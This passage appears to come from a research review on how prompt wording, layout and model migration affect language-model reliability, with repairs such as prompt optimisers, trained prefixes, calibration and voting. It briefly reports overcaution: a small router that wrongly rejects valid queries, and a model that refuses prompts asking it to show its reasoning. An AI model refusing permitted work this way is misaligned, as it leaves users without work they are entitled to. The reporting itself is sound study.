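Sadjoli and colleagues optimised prompts separately for five unnamed models from 2024. Their largest gain came on a task that involved extracting data from delivery notes and returning it as JSON. With the original prompt, Model B often returned "null" where it should have given a value, and scored 24.6%, while Models A, C and D scored between 60% and 77%. After TextGrad rewrote the instructions, Model B scored 73.1%, which is within the range of the other three models' original scores.

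Such large gains were rare. On the six other tasks with usable figures, the median change across the five models was 3.5 points. This excludes MMLU, a multiple-choice test, because three of the four columns of its printed scores repeat those for a mathematics test. The only other gain above 13 points was on a set of science questions, where Model A's score rose from 66.4% to 96.8%. The other models had scored at least 95% with the original prompt, so Model A's problem was probably the form of its answers. Adding randomly chosen worked examples to the original prompt, without an optimiser, raised its score to 97.4%.

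Some of the repairs fixed a mismatch with the scoring program rather than a failure to follow instructions. In one mathematics problem, Model D correctly worked out that a man had 91 trees left. Its response ended by saying he had 91 trees "after 10 years", and the program took the last number, 10, as the answer. The original prompt did not require the answer to come last. The optimised prompt included an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end, and the response passed.

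In another case, Model E wrapped its JSON in an explanation, which caused an error in the scoring program. A new prompt that banned extra text raised the model's average on that task from 62.5% to 72.6%. This result is less reliable than it looks, because the task had only 56 examples. All 56 were in the test set, so the optimiser had already used most of them.

Optimisation also changed which model looked best. Sadjoli and colleagues compared the model rankings before and after optimisation using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair switches. The average over eight tasks was 0.23, so only about 62% of pairs kept their order (ignoring ties).

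They conclude that a fair comparison needs an optimised prompt for each model. The argument is sound for a developer choosing a model for one application, but the tau exaggerates the effect. On the science questions, four of the five models started within 2.4 points of each other, so tiny changes in score could reorder them. The mathematics scores were also close, and nobody repeated the optimisation to see whether the ranking would stay the same.

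### The same rewrite can help one model and harm another

Small models often have protocol errors to repair, but they don't all have the same ones. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, tested models as routers. A router receives a user's query and has to answer with one of four labels: law, finance, healthcare, or a label that rejects the query as unsafe or off-topic. The main score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

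score = 2 × (accuracy on valid queries × accuracy on queries to reject) ÷ (sum of the two accuracies)

A model can't get a high score by rejecting everything. Granite 4 Tiny, a 7-billion-parameter IBM model, rejected 99.75% of the queries it should have rejected but sent only 37.29% of valid queries to the right place, so it scored 54.29.

Šléher and colleagues compared four prompts for seven models. The first was a standard prompt. The second came from DSPy, software that builds a prompt from a short description of the task and its permitted outputs. The third added worked examples that DSPy selected, and the fourth was GEPA's revision of the third.

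| Model | Standard prompt | DSPy prompt | With worked examples | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 94.55 | 93.56 | 95.74 | 95.58 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 93.81 | 89.70 | 94.19 | 89.88 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92.97 | 92.51 | 92.51 | 91.72 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90.58 | 80.64 | 70.43 | 81.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.79 | 77.99 | 90.87 | 82.94 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 60.35 | 20.17 | 67.79 | 48.92 |
| Granite 4 Tiny | 54.29 | 83.05 | 78.66 | 81.58 |

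The DSPy prompt raised Granite's score by 28.8 points without examples or search. But it lowered the scores of all six other models, including a 40-point drop for Qwen3.5 0.8B. Worked examples helped five models but badly hurt Qwen3.5 2B, which did best with the standard prompt. GEPA wasn't the best choice for any of the seven models. These are single runs, so the small differences mean little, but the large ones are hard to attribute to chance.

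With the repaired prompt, Granite sent more valid queries to the right place (90.9%), but it rejected only 76.5% of the queries it should have rejected, down from nearly 100%. On unsafe queries alone, its accuracy fell from almost 100% to 86.1%. A developer who cares more about blocking unsafe queries than about serving valid ones might prefer the unrepaired prompt.

Šléher and colleagues say that these models know the subject but don't reliably follow the required format. This explanation is incomplete, because the rejection label is one of the four permitted answers. A model that rejects a valid legal question may have followed the format but been too cautious. The DSPy prompt seems to have made Granite more willing to accept queries, whether or not they were valid. Worked examples did more for Mistral than make it accept more queries, since they raised its accuracy on valid queries by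 18.4 points and lowered its accuracy on the rest by only 5.3 points.

Even a fairly weak model can gain nothing from rewritten prompts. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, ran GPT-4o-mini on six tests of reasoning and knowledge. The plain prompts averaged 74.5%. After an optimiser rewrote them based on the model's errors, the average was between 74.0% and 74.3%, depending on how many examples the optimiser had. A likely reason, on the headroom account, is that the plain prompts already specified the form of the answer, for example by limiting it to "True" or "False", and so probably left few protocol errors to repair. The optimiser was also fairly weak, since GPT-4o-mini was its own proposer model.

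### A pattern that contradicts the instruction

Sometimes a model fails to follow a clear instruction because of the rest of the conversation. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told models to answer every question with a fixed phrase, such as "USA". They then inserted between 1 and 50 fabricated exchanges in which the assistant had answered "EU", and asked one more question. Language models learn in pretraining to continue patterns, and here the pattern conflicts with the instruction.

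Thirteen models followed such fixed-phrase instructions 27% of the time on average, ranging from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. They followed instructions 43% of the time when asked for a full response, such as a translation into Russian after a series of translations into French. Follow-up tests on three models suggest that varied responses are harder for a pattern to override than a single repeated word.

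Camassa and Shiller also tried a repair. They added a warning that the earlier answers were not the model's own, with a reminder to keep to the instruction once they stopped. These are the shares of responses that followed the instruction to answer "USA":

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
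| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

The average rose from 40% to 48%, but the six models differed so much that the change is not significant. Assuming each model would have followed the instruction every time without the fabricated answers, the five that improved recovered between 4% (Gemini) and 63% (GPT-5.2) of the loss.

The warning probably harmed Llama, which fell from 100% to 52%. It mentions the forbidden answer, which may have made Llama more likely to produce it. Camassa and Shiller think the drop is probably noise, because they ran only 15 trials for each number of fabricated exchanges. But the 52% is an average over several sets of 15 trials, and a model that reliably followed the instruction would be very unlikely to fail about half the trials in even one set.

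Letting a model reason before it answered helped more. Across all the fixed-phrase instructions, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 17% to 64% and Hermes-4 70B's from 2% to 68%. But in one case, Hermes wrote in its reasoning that every answer from then on should be "USA", and then answered "EU". It had understood the instruction, so clearer wording would probably not have helped.

### Which losses can a rewrite repair?

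Rewriting works best on errors of form and on requirements that the old prompt left unstated. The gains can be very large when a model fails in one consistent way, as Model B did with its "null" values and Granite did with its refusals. Errors of form are more common in small and older models, which is probably the main reason those models tend to gain more. Strong models make fewer of these errors, but the gpt-6 result shows that they can still benefit from information the original prompt lacked.

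For a long list of instructions, rewriting the prompt recovers a small but useful part of GPT-5-mini's loss and none of Sonnet's. Shortening the list or splitting it across several calls would address the cause directly. When the earlier conversation contradicts the instruction, a warning may help a lot or do harm, so it is worth testing on the particular model. An optimiser can't be expected to supply missing knowledge or lift a limit on output length.

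None of these studies measures the simplest case, in which a working prompt fails after a rewording and an optimiser tries to restore the original score. Anand and Chattaraj come closest to measuring the share of a loss that is recovered, but the loss they study comes from added demands. The studies with the largest gains started with a prompt that suited the model badly and had no earlier score to recover. They show that a better wording can exist and is sometimes easy to find, but the size of their gains doesn't show how much an optimiser would recover when only the wording or layout had changed.

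## Can the model be made indifferent to phrasing instead?

An optimiser that rewrites a prompt is looking for one wording that works. A different aim is to make every wording work. Suppose a model follows a request 90% of the time in one wording, 70% in another and 40% in a third. Choosing the best wording gives 90%, but the other two are as unreliable as before. Making the model indifferent to phrasing would bring all three to about 90%. (Indifference has no value by itself, since a model that followed every wording 40% of the time would be just as indifferent.)

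A developer who writes the whole prompt needs only one good wording. This helps less when users phrase their own requests, because an optimiser can't revise those requests before they are written.

### A prompt made of vectors

The earliest attempt in this section to make a model indifferent to phrasing uses a *soft prompt*. A language model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a fixed table. A text prompt can only use vectors from that table, whereas a soft prompt is a short sequence of extra vectors whose numbers can take any value. A soft prompt of 20 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, has 81,920 numbers to train, compared with billions of weights in the model.

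Each training step puts the soft prompt's vectors in front of a request, runs the model and measures its error in predicting the right response. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change to each number in the soft prompt would change the error. This calculation uses the model's weights, but the step adjusts only the soft prompt.

Li and Liang extended the idea in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) by placing trained vectors at every attention layer, not just at the input. Performance improved as prefixes grew to 200 vectors for summarising text and 10 for describing tables, then fell slightly. Training only the input vectors worked much worse.

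Trained vectors can produce a far wider range of model behaviours than text prompts can. Petrov, Torr and Bibi prove this in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023) for the case where the prompt, request and answer are each one token long. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 (3³) ways to assign an answer to each request. There are only three possible text prompts, so they can produce at most three of these assignments. Petrov and colleagues constructed a model in which a single trained vector can produce any of the 27, depending on its values.

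### Training a prefix to ignore rewording

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested whether a trained prefix can make a model less sensitive to phrasing. Unlike the studies of rewritten prompts, theirs used the same scale to measure the loss from rewording and how much of it the prefix recovered. Their models (T0, Flan-T5 and Alpaca) are small and long superseded, but the instructions used to tune them are public, so the researchers could tell which phrasings each model had been tuned on.

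They asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write the instructions they would use themselves, with 12 students for each task. This produced 319 instructions for what the paper counts as over 80 tasks. The main comparison used 160 of them: 20 for MMLU, treated as a single task, and 10 for each of 14 tasks from a collection called BIG-bench Lite (BBL). These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

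| Model | Phrasings seen in training | New phrasings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca-13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

The average loss is 3.8 points, although the paper's text puts it at more than five. The largest loss was on tasks with several categories to choose from, where Alpaca-7B fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. Sun and colleagues found that the loss did not generally shrink with size across Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, though the 11B version lost slightly less than the 3B one.

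On seven datasets, Flan-T5-11B did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. Both instructions required the same form of answer, so the model may have taken the form from the instruction and inferred the task from the input.

Part of the loss could be a scoring error. Sun and colleagues scored answers by probability ranking, which exaggerated sensitivity in Hua and colleagues' tests. But Sun and colleagues report that exact matching gave the same accuracy in most cases.

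For the repair, they had GPT-4 paraphrase instructions from about 1,000 training examples for each model. They then trained a prefix with two objectives. One was to predict the right response. The other was to give the same output probabilities after a paraphrase as after the original instruction, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

divergence = sum over all tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

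Here p and q are the probabilities of a token under the two instructions. If one instruction gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. It is 0 when both instructions give the same probabilities. Without the objective of predicting the right response, a prefix could minimize the divergence by making the model give the same answer to everything.

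The intention was to bring the model's internal representations of equivalent instructions closer together, though the objective acts only on the output. The students' phrasings played no part in the training, so they are a fair test of new wording:

| Model and benchmark | Seen phrasings | New phrasings | New phrasings with the prefix | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B, BBL | 56.1 | 51.9 | 53.7 | 0.43 |
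| Alpaca-7B, BBL | 47.6 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 0.79 |
| Flan-T5-3B, MMLU | 48.1 | 47.5 | 47.9 | 0.67 |
| Alpaca-7B, MMLU | 41.9 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 0.95 |

The first two rows are the most informative. Flan-T5 lost only 0.6 points on MMLU, so the share it recovered there means little. Accuracy on the familiar phrasings hardly changed, so the prefix narrowed the gap by raising accuracy on the unfamiliar ones.

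Nearly all of the improvement came from the second objective. A prefix trained on the same paraphrases without that objective raised accuracy on new phrasings by at most 0.3 points. Training all of the model's weights on the paraphrases lowered accuracy on new phrasings by 0.6 to 9.6 points.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. Flan-T5 gained 4.2 points on BBL's yes-or-no tasks but at most 0.4 on the other kinds. The representations of new and familiar instructions also moved closest together on the yes-or-no tasks, but on BBL's question answering they moved slightly apart and accuracy still rose a little.

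### What a trained prefix cannot do

Despite the large capacity of trained vectors, Petrov and colleagues prove that a prefix has a structural limit. In an attention layer, each position divides its attention among the positions it can draw on, in shares that add up to 1. A prefix takes some of this attention and scales down the rest equally:

new share for a token = old share × (1 − share taken by the prefix)

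If three words had shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the prefix takes half of the attention, they are left with 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much attention as the second. For a prefix of one vector, the layer's output becomes

new output = a × fixed vector + (1 − a) × old output

where a is the share taken by the prefix. The text affects how strongly the prefix pushes the output, but not the direction of the push. Longer prefixes allow more directions, though in practice the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined made little use of them. Changing the weights has no such limit, because it can alter which words the layer attends to.

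They illustrate the limit with tiny models. One had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order, with 91% accuracy. Training all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but training a prefix instead gave 0%. Another model had learned four tasks and had no way to tell which one was wanted, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A suitable prefix raised its accuracy to at least 90% on any of the four. In a deeper model, a prefix could also combine two known skills, sorting digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. But using a prefix gave only 1% accuracy on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred.

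*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. With exactly as many trained values as the prefix, LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, so the prefix did not fail because it had too few trained values.

The proof assumes a single attention layer whose input is unchanged apart from the prefix. This holds for a model's first layer, but later layers receive input that the prefix has already altered, so their attention can shift. Petrov and colleagues argue that even these shifts are more limited than those that new weights can produce. They also acknowledge that their experiments use toy problems.

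In reply, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that prefixes do change attention patterns substantially in deep language models, yet still perform worse than LoRA. It attributes this to competition between the prefix and the input for attention. If a model attended equally to every position, a prefix of 20 vectors would take 20% of the attention with an 80-token input, but only 1% with a 1,980-token input. The longer of the two can therefore weaken the other's influence. The paper's alternative moves the trained part outside the attention calculation. In six tests with little training data, it beat ordinary prefix-tuning by 29.4 points on average and LoRA by 8.1. But it adds a trained matrix to each layer it modifies, so it is closer to changing the model than to prompting it.

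Other theorems seem to contradict the limit. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a proof that a model with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another when it has the right prefix. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a similar result for a broad class of smooth functions, using one attention layer with random, untrained weights. Their layer works like a classical statistical method that answers a query with an average of known values, weighted toward the closest examples.

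These results are compatible with the limit because the prefix can hold the answers. Petrov and colleagues' own high-capacity model stores a lookup table in the trained vector. As they point out, someone who already had a table of the right responses wouldn't need to train anything. The theorems prove that a suitable prefix exists, but not that training would find it for an ordinary language model.

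In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a model as a predictor trained on many tasks that uses the prompt as evidence of which task it has been given. They tested this by training small networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. A soft prompt of six vectors then gave the best possible predictions for a coin that lands on one side 20% of the time, and no sequence of six ordinary flips did as well. But no prefix fully adapted a network to a coin that was equally likely to have a bias of 20% or 80%. More evidence narrows the predictions toward a single bias, so a prefix can't limit them to exactly those two. Training the weights could solve this case.

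Text prompts face stricter limits. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. In their analysis, a prompt much shorter than the task usually doesn't help a model that was failing, and a prompt much longer than the task tends to make the model give the same answer to all queries with the same length and last token. The proofs cover worst cases and idealised models, so they don't rule out finding a good prompt for a particular application.

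None of these limits seriously hinders repairing sensitivity to wording. A model that follows an instruction in one phrasing already has the skill, and prefixes are good at eliciting existing skills.

### Which methods steady a model against layout?

In August 2025, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared several repairs on the same tasks. They used eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each in ten layouts. The baseline was a prompt with two worked examples in the same layout as the question. They compared it with these methods:

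- *Batch calibration* corrects for a model's general preference for certain labels.
- *Template ensembles* average the probabilities of each label over several layouts.
- *Sensitivity-aware decoding* penalises answers whose probability changes when random tokens in the input change.
- *LoRA with format augmentation* trains a small correction to the weights on examples in varied layouts.

Batch calibration reduced the spread between the best and worst layouts most reliably. The reduction was statistically significant for six of the eight models, and accuracy rose for all eight. Template ensembles reduced the spread for four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad layout could distort the average. LoRA raised accuracy most but reduced the spread for only one model and increased it for another. Adding an objective that rewarded consistent answers across layouts made LoRA worse on both measures.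 Sun and colleagues' similar objective had helped when they trained only a prefix, so the benefit may depend on which parameters are trained.

Batch calibration works by comparing each prediction with the average over a batch of questions:

adjusted score of a label = its log probability for this question − its average log probability over the batch

Suppose a layout makes the model favour "yes", so that the average log probabilities are −0.25 for "yes" and −1.6 for "no". For one question, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, with logs of −0.51 and −0.92. Subtracting the averages gives scores of −0.26 for "yes" and 0.68 for "no", so the answer changes to "no".

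This correction assumes that the labels are about equally common. If "yes" is the right answer to 90% of the questions, a high average for "yes" is correct, and removing it causes errors. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this by making one label account for 90% of each dataset. All the methods did worse, especially batch calibration. Its average rank among the five approaches worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind the plain baseline at 2.7. LoRA stayed first, at 1.7, but its accuracy fell below the baseline when they trained it on a dataset from elsewhere.

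Batch calibration also requires a fixed set of labels, so it can't help with a request to write an essay of at least 400 words. This restriction is serious because models were less stable in every case when they had to write out the answer rather than rank the options.

The larger models were less sensitive to layout. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. On single tasks, the spread could still reach 8 to 10 points for the two large models. Asking the same question in several layouts and taking the most common answer reduced the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Some reduction is almost guaranteed, since each vote already mixes several layouts. Accuracy did not fall, so voting did not reduce the spread just by making the answers uniformly worse.

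A method that needs less compute puts the variety inside the prompt. *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles* (Ngweta, Kate and colleagues, 2025) calls this Mixture of Formats. Each of five worked examples has a different layout, and the prompt also includes an instruction to rewrite each example in another layout. The idea comes from computer vision, where training on varied styles stops a model from associating a style with an answer.

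The results vary by task, as these accuracies for Llama-3-70B across ten versions of each prompt show:

| Task | Ordinary examples, worst to best | Mixed layouts, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 24.8% to 52.4% | 46.4% to 53.5% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 62.4% to 83.9% | 78.7% to 85.1% |
| Type of stereotype | 13.9% to 22.9% | 71.2% to 79.5% |
| Counting words with a given letter | 47.2% to 50.7% | 47.5% to 51.2% |

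Mixing the layouts greatly reduced the spread on the first two tasks, mostly by raising the worst score. On the third, accuracy rose by about 60 points, but the spread barely changed. This suggests that the ordinary prompt had failed in some consistent way, and that the mixture fixed that failure without making the model much less sensitive to layout. On a few of the 16 datasets, the mixture increased the spread for one of the four models. It also lowered average accuracy in some cases. Falcon-11B, for example, fell from 63.8% to 55.3% on the task about implication. Ngweta and colleagues did not test the mixed layouts and the rewriting instruction separately, so it isn't clear which of the two helped.

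### Training on related wordings

Changing the model's weights could in principle be the broadest fix. In *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Alpaca to produce similar hidden states for paraphrases of an instruction, and different ones when the same instruction came with another input and answer. On altered instructions the model had not seen, accuracy was on average 2.5 points higher than after ordinary tuning on the same data. The model had seen the tasks themselves in training, so this tested only new wording.

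Dong and colleagues tried several remedies on IFEval++, which tests instruction following directly. Training Qwen2.5-7B for 312 steps on Alpaca's general instruction data slightly reduced its reliability. Training it for as many steps on new variants of IFEval prompts instead raised the share of cases in which it passed all ten versions from about 35% to above 45%.

The second dataset was very similar to the test. Dong and colleagues removed prompts that exactly matched a test prompt, but both sets came from the same 541 originals. The smaller model was trained on responses that Llama-3.3-70B had written and that had passed the check, so it may also have learned how to satisfy these particular kinds of limit. The gain is good evidence that training can restore reliability on familiar kinds of instruction, but weak evidence that it makes a model indifferent to wording in general.

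Giving models more time to reason usually helped too, particularly GPT-5-mini. It made Qwen3-32B less reliable.

In the most effective remedy, which required no change to the model, Dong and colleagues drew several answers to each prompt and kept one that passed the check. With three answers per prompt, the small models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B became more reliable than Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model in the study. The benefit levelled off at around 12 answers.

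Extra attempts can greatly raise a model's chance of passing every version of a prompt. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten versions, and all attempts are independent. With one attempt per version, it would pass all ten in 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of cases. With three, its chance of at least one pass on a given version rises to 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and its chance of doing so on all ten rises to 0.992¹⁰, or 92%. Real gains are smaller because failures cluster on hard prompts.

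Such gains require a checker, and Dong and colleagues assumed that a reliable one was available. They suggest that a language model could extract the limits from a request and a program could then test the answers against them. If the limits are extracted incorrectly, the system may keep a wrong answer. The model that writes the answers also remains as sensitive to wording as before, since the checker only hides its failures.

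### Cost, access and breadth

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix trained for consistency | Model internals | One training run | New phrasings of classification and multiple-choice tasks, on small models |
| Changing the weights | Model weights | One training run and suitable data | Mostly tasks and instructions like those in the training data |
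| Batch calibration | Label probabilities | Almost none | Fixed labels that are about equally common |
| Voting over layouts | Output only | One run per layout | Short answers that a program can compare |
| Mixed layouts in the examples | Output only | A longer prompt | Changes of layout, on some tasks and models |
| Several answers and a checker | Output only | One run per answer, plus the checker | Instructions that a program can verify |

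The right choice depends mainly on access to the model. Developers who run an open model can train it, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest starting by training a prefix, which did much less damage than training all the weights. Those who use a commercial model through its provider are mostly limited to methods that need only the output. Of these, drawing several answers has the best support for limits on length or format, and it requires few extra answers when the first usually passes, since the system can stop there.

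Nobody in these studies tested whether a repair holds for qualities that a program can't check, such as tone or the soundness of advice.

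## Does the repair survive a change of model?

A prompt fitted to one model may have to work on another within a year. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide advises developers to pin their software to a dated snapshot of a model, because even snapshots from the same family can respond differently to the same prompt. But a pinned snapshot lasts only until the provider withdraws it. Tursio, the database search company, had a year's notice that GPT-4-32k would shut down. It moved to GPT-4.5-preview, then got three months' notice that this model would shut down too. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that in about 80% of real switches from a retired model, developers acted only after the model stopped responding. The share was higher when providers gave less notice.

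### Two companies that switched models

Tursio's software calls a language model 33 times on average to answer one question, so a slight loss of reliability can matter. If every call had to succeed, a failure rate of 0.06% per call would spoil 2% of the answers.

The old prompt for finding the conditions in a question, simplified here, had three short rules followed by some worked examples. The rules were to extract the filters, write column names with underscores, and not put those names in quotation marks. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 left out the sort order when a question asked about change "over time", shortened column names until they no longer matched the database, and split some values at underscores.

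The new prompt keeps the rules about column names and adds several others. The output must be a list in square brackets with commas between the filters, or an empty list if there are none. The model must infer columns that the question only implies, and values must match the question's wording, apart from obvious typos. Such additions lengthened Tursio's prompts from a few lines to about a page.

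The worked examples in the new prompt are very literal. In two of the three, the request is for records "between" a date in 2018 and one in 2009, and the sample answer keeps the dates in that order, so no record could match. A model that corrected the order would depart from the example.

With the rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 went from passing 98% of the tests back to 100%, but Tripathi and colleagues work for Tursio and used the failed tests to revise the prompts. They have since built a separate set of 110 questions for future migrations, including some with conditions that the user only implies. Their first migration took a couple of months, and they report that the new procedure takes a couple of weeks.

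Verint, which sells customer-service software, had a different experience. Its question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month and ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was soon to be retired. The prompt requires the model to answer only from the supplied documents, return the answer in XML (a format that marks each part with tags), and set a flag when it can't answer.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* describes how Verint's team ran this old prompt on the possible replacements. On Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the estimated share of correct answers was 4.9 points higher than on Haiku for Verint's own questions, and 4.8 points higher for HotpotQA, a public question set. There was no loss to recover. The team then tried five adapted prompts to see if Nova could do better still. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to the old prompt on the same model, with 90% intervals:

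| Prompt | Verint's questions: change in correctness | Declined to answer | HotpotQA: change in correctness | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | – | 2.1% | – | 4.0% |
| Key instructions in capitals | +2.6 (−2.0 to +7.6) | 7.4% | +1.7 (−1.1 to +4.6) | 5.0% |
| Capitals and a request for evidence | +2.0 (−2.3 to +6.5) | 6.4% | 0.0 (−2.7 to +2.6) | 5.0% |
| Amazon's rewriting tool | +2.5 (−1.6 to +7.0) | 1.1% | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) | 2.5% |
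| MIPROv2, scored by word overlap | +8.0 (+3.0 to +13.7) | 7.5% | −0.5 (−4.0 to +3.1) | 7.5% |
| MIPROv2, scored by a judge model | +6.6 (+1.7 to +12.2) | 6.4% | −2.2 (−5.9 to +1.4) | 6.5% |

None of the five was clearly better on both sets. The two MIPROv2 prompts did better on Verint's questions partly because they made Nova decline to answer about three times as often. Verint prefers a declined answer to a wrong one, so this is an improvement up to a point. But the team had tuned both prompts on HotpotQA questions, and neither helped there.

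The intervals are wide partly because the judge model was unreliable. On Verint's questions, it accepted about 90% of the answers that people considered correct, but also 38% of those they considered wrong. The team estimated these error rates by hand and included the uncertainty in the intervals. The loss from Amazon's tool is barely statistically significant. With ten comparisons at the 90% level, about one would look significant even if nothing had changed.

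Three of Verint's other candidates could not reliably produce the XML format under the old prompt. The team dropped two of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. A few examples of correct output quickly fixed the problem for the third, Qwen3-32B, which Verint then chose as the main replacement for Haiku.

The results of the two cases conflict less than they seem to. Tursio's old prompt left requirements unstated, and its loss was small. Verint's prompt already specified the format, the permitted sources and what to do when no answer was available, and several of the new models were better at the task than Haiku. A small addition to the prompt fixed Qwen3-32B's trouble with XML, much as small additions fixed the protocol errors in the studies of rewritten prompts.

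### How a more obedient model breaks an old prompt

Tursio's developers had relied on their earlier model to infer requirements that their prompt didn't state, and GPT-4.1 often didn't infer them. Any prompt with an unstated requirement can fail in the same way if the new model follows only explicit instructions.

OpenAI said in its *Prompt Migration Guide* that GPT-4.1 could take an unclear or badly phrased instruction literally and produce unexpected results. Anthropic is more precise about Claude Opus 4.8, saying that it doesn't silently extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that the user hasn't made. For example, if a prompt asks for the dates in the first column of a table to be in the form 5 March 2026, an older model might format every date in the table that way, while a literal one would change only the first column.

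Old prompts can also contain wording that compensates for a weakness the new model no longer has. For example, a developer might have written "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" because an older model rarely used a search tool. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models, so such emphatic wording can make them use a tool too often. The remedy is to ask in an ordinary tone.

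More literal instruction following doesn't explain every failure. On Tursio's tests, GPT-4.5-preview also returned output in the wrong format, printed messages that the software couldn't read, and added incorrect sort orders. Adding unrequested material isn't following instructions literally. Companies also have a commercial reason to describe a broken prompt as a side effect of better instruction following.

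A new model can also lose some abilities while improving on average. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested this with two fixed prompts that ask a model to judge how relevant a document is to a search. It counts a *regression* when a newer version can no longer do something its predecessor could. For example, if a new model fixes ten errors in a hundred cases but fails six that the old model got right, accuracy rises by four points despite the six regressions.

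In that study, a prompt with a detailed scoring rubric led to many more regressions than a simple prompt in nearly all the model families. The rubric may have depended more on how a particular model interpreted it, but a more complicated procedure also gives any model more chances to make mistakes. Regressions became less common over a series of smaller updates to one model, so a major new version is probably riskier than a minor one.

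### From longer prompts to shorter ones

Tursio followed OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1 and made its prompts longer and more explicit. More recent advice mostly goes the other way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* tells developers not to carry over every instruction from older prompts, because many spell out the process in the detail that earlier models needed. With GPT-5.5, that detail can add noise or make the answers mechanical. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that OpenAI recommends starting with the smallest prompt that does the job and adjusting it on representative examples.

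Anthropic gives similar advice in *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, warning that skills (files of instructions for a type of task) written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. A brief instruction can now replace a list of every behaviour to avoid. Google's advice for Gemini 3, quoted in Tom's Guide's *You're prompting Gemini 3 wrong according to Google's new user guide*, is also to be concise and direct. Google's *Prompt design strategies* still asks for clear and specific instructions.

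The older and newer advice are compatible if developers separate what they want from how the model should do it. A literal model needs every requirement stated, including ones that once seemed too obvious to mention, but it may not need a list of steps. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as literal and thorough, and recommends that developers define what counts as success and when the model should stop.

For agents, the prompt is only part of the text that may need revision. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better than the company's earlier models at following instructions, especially long ones, but also more sensitive to everything else in its input, including skills and files such as AGENTS.md, which hold standing instructions for coding agents. If one of these files is unclear or conflicts with the request, the model may pause before the work is done. OpenAI strongly recommends checking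 all such files and stating that the user's instructions take priority. It also suggests telling the model to name the file and quote the instruction that made it stop.

Some old techniques no longer work in any wording. Developers used to write the first few words of Claude's answer, for example to make it begin with JSON. Since the Claude 4.6 models, such a request returns an error, and Anthropic recommends a separate feature that enforces the format. On Claude Fable 5, a prompt that tells the model to write out its internal reasoning can trigger a refusal, after which the software may pass the request to an older model. Developers might therefore have to drop an optimised prompt that asks the model to show all its reasoning, even if it worked well before.

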